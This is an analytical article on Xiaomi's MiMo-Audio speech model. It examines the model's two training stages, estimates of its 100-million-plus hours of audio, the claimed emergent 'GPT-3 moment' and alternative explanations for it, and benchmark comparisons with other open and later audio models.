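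The case for training on real speech is also stronger for languages with little text. Cuervo and Marxer noted that knowledge from an English text model may not transfer to speech in another language, and a language without a standard written form has no text to synthesise. The speech-only curves still apply to these languages, and developers start near the low end of the curves because they have little audio. GSLM2's smallest English model, trained on 600 hours, scored 59.8% on grammar, and most languages in the YODAS collection have less than a tenth as much audio.

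## The 100-million-hour training run: MiMo-Audio

Most experiments on learning language from speech use at most about 7 million hours of recordings. Xiaomi trained MiMo-Audio on more than ten times as much, and its team argues that this scale gave the model abilities that smaller runs had not produced. *MiMo-Audio* first appeared on September 19, 2025, and was revised in December. It includes learning curves for several abilities, which makes it the best available evidence on the effects of training on this much audio.

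### Two stages of training

Xiaomi started from MiMo-7B-Base, its 7-billion-parameter text model, and attached two smaller networks. A patch encoder packs the audio codes into 6.25 positions per second of audio, and a patch decoder converts the model's output back into audio codes.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in training | Patch encoder, text model | Patch encoder, text model, patch decoder |
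| Loss counted on | Text only | Text and audio |
| Kinds of example | Interleaved speech and text, transcription, audio captions, plain text | The same four, plus speech continuation, synthesis, and synthesis with style instructions |
| Text tokens | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Audio tokens, at 6.25 a second | 1.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

In stage 1 the model learned to understand sound but was not trained to produce it. In stage 2 it learned to speak with the help of text. Whenever it generates speech, it alternates five text tokens with five patches of sound. Five patches last 0.8 seconds, and at 150 words a minute a speaker says fewer than three text tokens' worth of words in that time, so the text gets ahead of the speech. In a 30-second answer, the model has written all of its roughly 100 text tokens by the time it has produced 16 seconds of speech, and it generates the rest with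 the full text already written.

The loss also gives text more weight than audio. Each text token has a weight of 100, while the eight codes that describe a frame of audio have a combined weight of 36.

### From tokens back to hours

*MiMo-Audio* describes its data as "over one hundred million" hours in the abstract and "hundreds of millions" in the data section, and its token counts help to reconcile the two. At 22,500 positions per hour of audio, the 1.4 trillion audio tokens of stage 1 come to about 62 million hours and the 2.4 trillion of stage 2 to about 107 million, for a total of about 169 million trained hours.

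The figure in the abstract therefore matches stage 2 alone. "Hundreds of millions" is more than both stages combined, which suggests that it counts audio before filtering. At the 44% retention rate of *MOSS-Speech*, 107 million retained hours would require about 240 million raw hours.

The number of distinct hours is much less certain. All four kinds of example in stage 1 appear again in stage 2, and Xiaomi does not state whether stage 2 used new recordings for them. The corpus has at most 107 million distinct hours if stage 1 used a subset of the stage 2 audio, but could have up to 169 million if the two stages shared no audio.

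Audio can also repeat within a stage. The same transcribed podcast can serve as a transcription example, with the sound before the text, as a synthesis example, with the text before the sound, and as a speech continuation example. If each recording in stage 2 appeared in two formats on average, the distinct audio would total only about 53 million hours. Some of it is also not speech, because the captioned audio includes music and other sounds. "Over 100 million" is therefore well supported as a count of trained hours, but less so as a count of different hours of speech.

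### A jump partway through the run

Xiaomi's team tracked four abilities during training. The first two are answering written questions aloud and answering spoken questions aloud. The team measured both with SpeechMMLU, which it made by having a commercial synthesiser read out 8,549 questions on 34 subjects from the written exam MMLU. The model gets five solved examples before each question. The other two abilities are voice conversion, which means repeating a sentence in another person's voice, and translating spoken English into spoken Chinese. For these, the model gets 16 pairs of recordings as examples.

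On all four, the team reports that performance was negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply, then improved more slowly and plateaued.

The charts run to about 2 trillion "train tokens", while stage 2 used 5 trillion tokens in total, 2.4 trillion of them audio. The count almost certainly starts with stage 2, because all these tasks need spoken output and the patch decoder was not trained before then. The jump came after about 31 million hours of stage 2 if the count includes only audio tokens, or about 15 million if it also includes text. Either way, the model acquired these abilities within the first third of stage 2, although it had already trained on 62 million hours in stage 1.

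### The case for a "GPT-3 moment"

Xiaomi compares this jump to GPT-3, the text model OpenAI published in 2020. GPT-3 could attempt a new task given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which convinced many researchers that predicting the next word at a large enough scale produces general abilities. Xiaomi argues that the same holds for speech.

None of the seven kinds of training example involves turning one recording into another. Yet when given 16 paired examples, the model can change a sentence's voice, emotion or speed, remove background noise, or translate the speech. Earlier speech models usually needed separate tuning for each of these tasks. The team argues that predicting real recordings in detail forces a model to learn how voices, moods and rooms affect sound, so a set of paired examples becomes one more pattern to continue.

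Answering exam questions aloud and converting voices have little in common, but both abilities appeared at about the same point, which suggests to the team that they depend on a shared skill. A threshold in the amount of training data would also explain why others had not reported such a jump, since Xiaomi says its corpus is ten times the size of any earlier open speech model's.

The model also kept most of its knowledge when it switched from text to speech, scoring 72.5% on written questions with written answers and 69.1% when both were spoken. Given a short recording, it can continue a debate in which both speakers stick to their positions, or a talk show in which the audience cheers at suitable moments. The team selected these demonstrations, but a model that had only learned to read text aloud could not produce them.

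### Other explanations for the jump

The curves come from a single run, in which the learning rate changed along with the amount of audio. Xiaomi trained no model on less audio for comparison. OpenAI's evidence for GPT-3 was stronger in this respect because it compared eight separately trained models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Those models differed in size but were trained on the same amount of text, so GPT-3 is not a precedent for a jump caused by more data.

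The low starting scores partly reflect the training schedule. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score near zero means that the model did not produce a recognisable answer, as one would expect from a patch decoder that had only just begun to learn. Scores on all four tasks would stay low until the model could speak clearly enough for an evaluator to score it, and would then rise together even without any new understanding shared across the tasks. In the September 2025 version of *MiMo-Audio*, the axis of the translation chart starts at 45, so a flat beginning there does not mean a score of zero.

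Learning to speak clearly probably does not fully explain the jump, because speech synthesisers become intelligible after 100,000 hours of audio or less, and this model needed at least 15 million. It may also have had to learn something else, such as copying the format of the examples in speech. The team's charts do not show the word error rate of the model's synthetic speech over the same period, which would help to separate the two explanations.

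Voice conversion also depends on what the audio tokens contain. Xiaomi's team measured how well different tokenisers preserve a speaker's voice when audio is converted to tokens and back. On English recordings, its own tokeniser scored 0.85 for similarity to the original speaker, and the one used for GLM-4-Voice scored 0.12. A model trained on GLM-4-Voice's tokens could hardly learn to imitate a voice, however many hours of audio it had. The team calls its approach "lossless", which is too strong for a score of 0.85, but its tokens keep far more of the voice than many rivals' do.

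A crawl of this size must also contain natural examples of some of the "unseen" tasks. Interpreters repeat speeches in another language, and language courses give the same sentence in two languages. A model can learn a good deal about translation from such recordings even if nobody labelled them as translation data.

The most useful missing experiment would use the same design and number of training steps, but make ten passes over a random tenth of the recordings. If the jump still appeared, it would come from longer training rather than from more varied audio.

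### Against other open models

Xiaomi compared versions of MiMo-Audio and three other open models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. The other models were Baichuan-Audio, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio and StepFun's Step-Audio2-mini. The first four rows are SpeechMMLU scores. MMAU tests understanding of speech, music and environmental sounds.

| Test | Baichuan-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Step-Audio2-mini | MiMo-Audio |
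|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, written answer | 71.1% | 70.7% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Spoken question, written answer | 29.9% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Written question, spoken answer | 16.7% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 71.5% |
| Spoken question, spoken answer | 31.9% | 11.8% | 51.8% | 69.1% |
| MMAU | 25.9% | 28.6% | 60.3% | 66.0% |

MiMo-Audio leads Kimi-Audio by only 1.6 points when the models listen to a question and answer in writing. Kimi-Audio's raw corpus was about 13 million hours, so if MiMo-Audio's extra audio produced this lead, it improved understanding of spoken questions very little. The leads are larger for spoken answers, where MiMo-Audio beats Step-Audio2-mini by 8 points when the questions are written and by 17 when they are spoken.

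Part of that advantage must come from the way the model speaks. It writes its answer slightly ahead of saying it, so answering aloud is close to answering in writing and reading out the result. On spoken questions it scores 69.5% when it answers in writing and 69.1% when it answers in speech, which supports this explanation. Rival models that speak differently may lose more knowledge when they answer aloud, whatever the size of their corpus.

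Step-Audio2-mini's 51.8% also casts some doubt on the idea of a threshold. According to Xiaomi, no earlier open model was trained on more than about a tenth as much audio as MiMo-Audio, or roughly 10 million hours. That is below even the lower estimate of where MiMo-Audio's jump occurred, yet Step-Audio2-mini could answer about half of the questions aloud.

Some of the lowest scores reflect a failure to follow the test format. Kimi-Audio's 0.0% is far below what guessing would produce, and the model did respectably on other tests after instruction tuning. On MMAU it rose from 28.6% to 68.2%, while MiMo-Audio rose from 66.0% to 74.9%, so MiMo-Audio's lead shrank from 37 points to less than 7. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 scored 73.3%, which is 16 questions behind MiMo-Audio on a test of 1,000, a difference that could be chance.

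Xiaomi also emphasises the small difference between the model's written and spoken performance, but the difference was larger on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. The table shows instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Written answers | Spoken answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 72.9% | 60.2% | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 70.2% | 67.2% | 3.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 59.4% | 51.0% | 8.4 |
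| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.2% | 53.6% | 0.6 |
| Step-Audio2-mini | 50.9% | 47.5% | 3.4 |

MiMo-Audio is the best open model in both columns, but its score also drops the most when it answers in speech. Xiaomi lists several faults that may contribute, including mispronounced words, symbols and formulas, unstable sound quality and sudden changes in the character of the voice. It plans to address them with reinforcement learning, not more audio. Reasoning before answering improved the model's speech understanding but made it worse on sounds and music, because it hallucinated details while reasoning.

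### Recognition errors and an outside test

In basic transcription, MiMo-Audio did worst of the three models Xiaomi compared. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings was 3.50%, against 1.87% for Step-Audio2-mini and 2.13% for Kimi-Audio. On AISHELL's Mandarin recordings, the rates were 1.65%, 0.95% and 0.62%, in the same order. The paper's September version listed 3.76% and 1.78% for MiMo-Audio, so the revision narrowed the gap without changing the ranking. Whisper large-v2 reached 2.7% on the same English test in 2022 after training on less than a hundredth as much audio.

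MiMo-Audio's speech synthesis results were mixed. On the common voice-cloning test, its English error rate was 5.37%, worse than Step-Audio2-mini's 3.18% and far above the 1.5% to 2.5% of recent dedicated synthesisers. In Chinese it did slightly better than Step-Audio2-mini, with 1.96% against 2.13%. It was strongest at following instructions about how to speak, where it beat OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts by 72.6 to 68.5 in English and 70.5 to 51.1 in Chinese. These results fit a design that preserves voice and manner and uses much of its capacity for details that speech recognition does not need.

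The developers of ConvexLLM, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Microsoft, have since tested the released MiMo-Audio alongside other open models. The table takes the scores and reported audio hours from *ConvexLLM*. The VoiceBench score is the average of eleven tests of spoken assistants, including answering questions, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

| Model | Audio hours | VoiceBench | SpeechMMLU | MMAU | LibriSpeech WER, clean |
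|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | Over 100 million | 67.0 | 56.0% | 76.6% | 3.19% |
| Kimi-Audio | About 13 million | 70.3 | 67.4% | 66.2% | 1.40% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Millions | 73.0 | 40.7% | 74.2% | 1.72% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 520,000 | 51.5 | 37.8% | 52.6% | 2.29% |
| ConvexLLM | At most 271,000 | 75.4 | 73.4% | 62.5% | 2.39% |

MiMo-Audio had the best MMAU score of the eleven models tested but the highest error rate on both parts of LibriSpeech. It did not lead on SpeechMMLU, a test of spoken knowledge, where it scored 56.0% with written answers. Xiaomi measured 69.5% with five solved examples in the prompt, so the model seems to depend on those examples or to have lost some ability in later tuning.

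The hours column predicts the ranking poorly, partly because it leaves out the audio used to train borrowed components such as ConvexLLM's Whisper encoder. ConvexLLM's text model, Qwen3.5-9B, is also larger and newer than Xiaomi's, which probably accounts for much of its lead on knowledge questions. The comparison shows that a developer can match or beat MiMo-Audio on questions about spoken words while collecting far less audio, but it cannot show that the 100 million hours were wasted.

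*Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (2026) describes an add-on that lets an existing model for text and images handle speech without any training. On several tests where the answer lies mainly in what people say, the combined model matched or beat models trained on sound. MiMo-Audio did best on tone of voice and non-speech sounds, which are a different kind of evidence.

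### Later runs of similar size

The closest comparison is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, which used 100 million hours of audio-visual material. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists 1.99 trillion audio tokens in the main pretraining stage, or about 88 million hours at 6.25 tokens a second, the same rate as Xiaomi's. Another 0.29 trillion tokens come from video with sound. Counting them all as audio would bring the total to 101 million hours, but some of them must encode pictures.

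The larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni trained on about as much audio as MiMo-Audio, so the number of hours can't explain why it does better. Its error rates on the two parts of LibriSpeech are 1.11% and 2.23%, about a third of MiMo-Audio's in the outside test, and it scores 82.2% on MMAU, against the 74.9% that Xiaomi reported for MiMo-Audio. The difference could come from the model's size, which is hundreds of billions of parameters, or from its audio encoder, which learned from 40 million hours of machine-transcribed speech before the main training began.

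Alibaba's team also found that, even with 100 million hours of audio, its model answered spoken questions substantially worse than the same questions in writing. To reduce the gap, the team had the model answer the written version and used that answer as the training target for the spoken one. The team trained the part of the system that produces speech on more than 20 million hours, then continued training it on a higher-quality subset because noisy recordings had caused it to hallucinate. Alibaba, like Xiaomi, compares finished systems, so its results cannot show how much worse the model would have been with 10 or 50 million hours.

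Xiaomi later built a speech synthesiser at this scale, MiMo-V2-TTS, and released it on March 18, 2026. It gives the pretraining data as over 100 million hours of speech, but as "hundreds of millions" on its developer platform. It gave the same two figures for MiMo-Audio. Xiaomi advertises singing and control over mood within a single sentence, but it also used reinforcement learning, so these abilities cannot be credited to the audio alone.

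Xiaomi has changed its design for understanding sound. MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 310 billion parameters trained on 48 trillion tokens of all kinds, receives sound from a dedicated encoder through a small connecting network. Xiaomi started with the weights of MiMo-Audio's tokeniser and trained the encoder further to understand audio better. It also offers a separate speech recogniser, *MiMo-V2.5-ASR*, aimed at Chinese dialects, background noise and overlapping speakers. A separate model may be cheaper to run, and MiMo-Audio's transcription errors gave Xiaomi another reason to build one.
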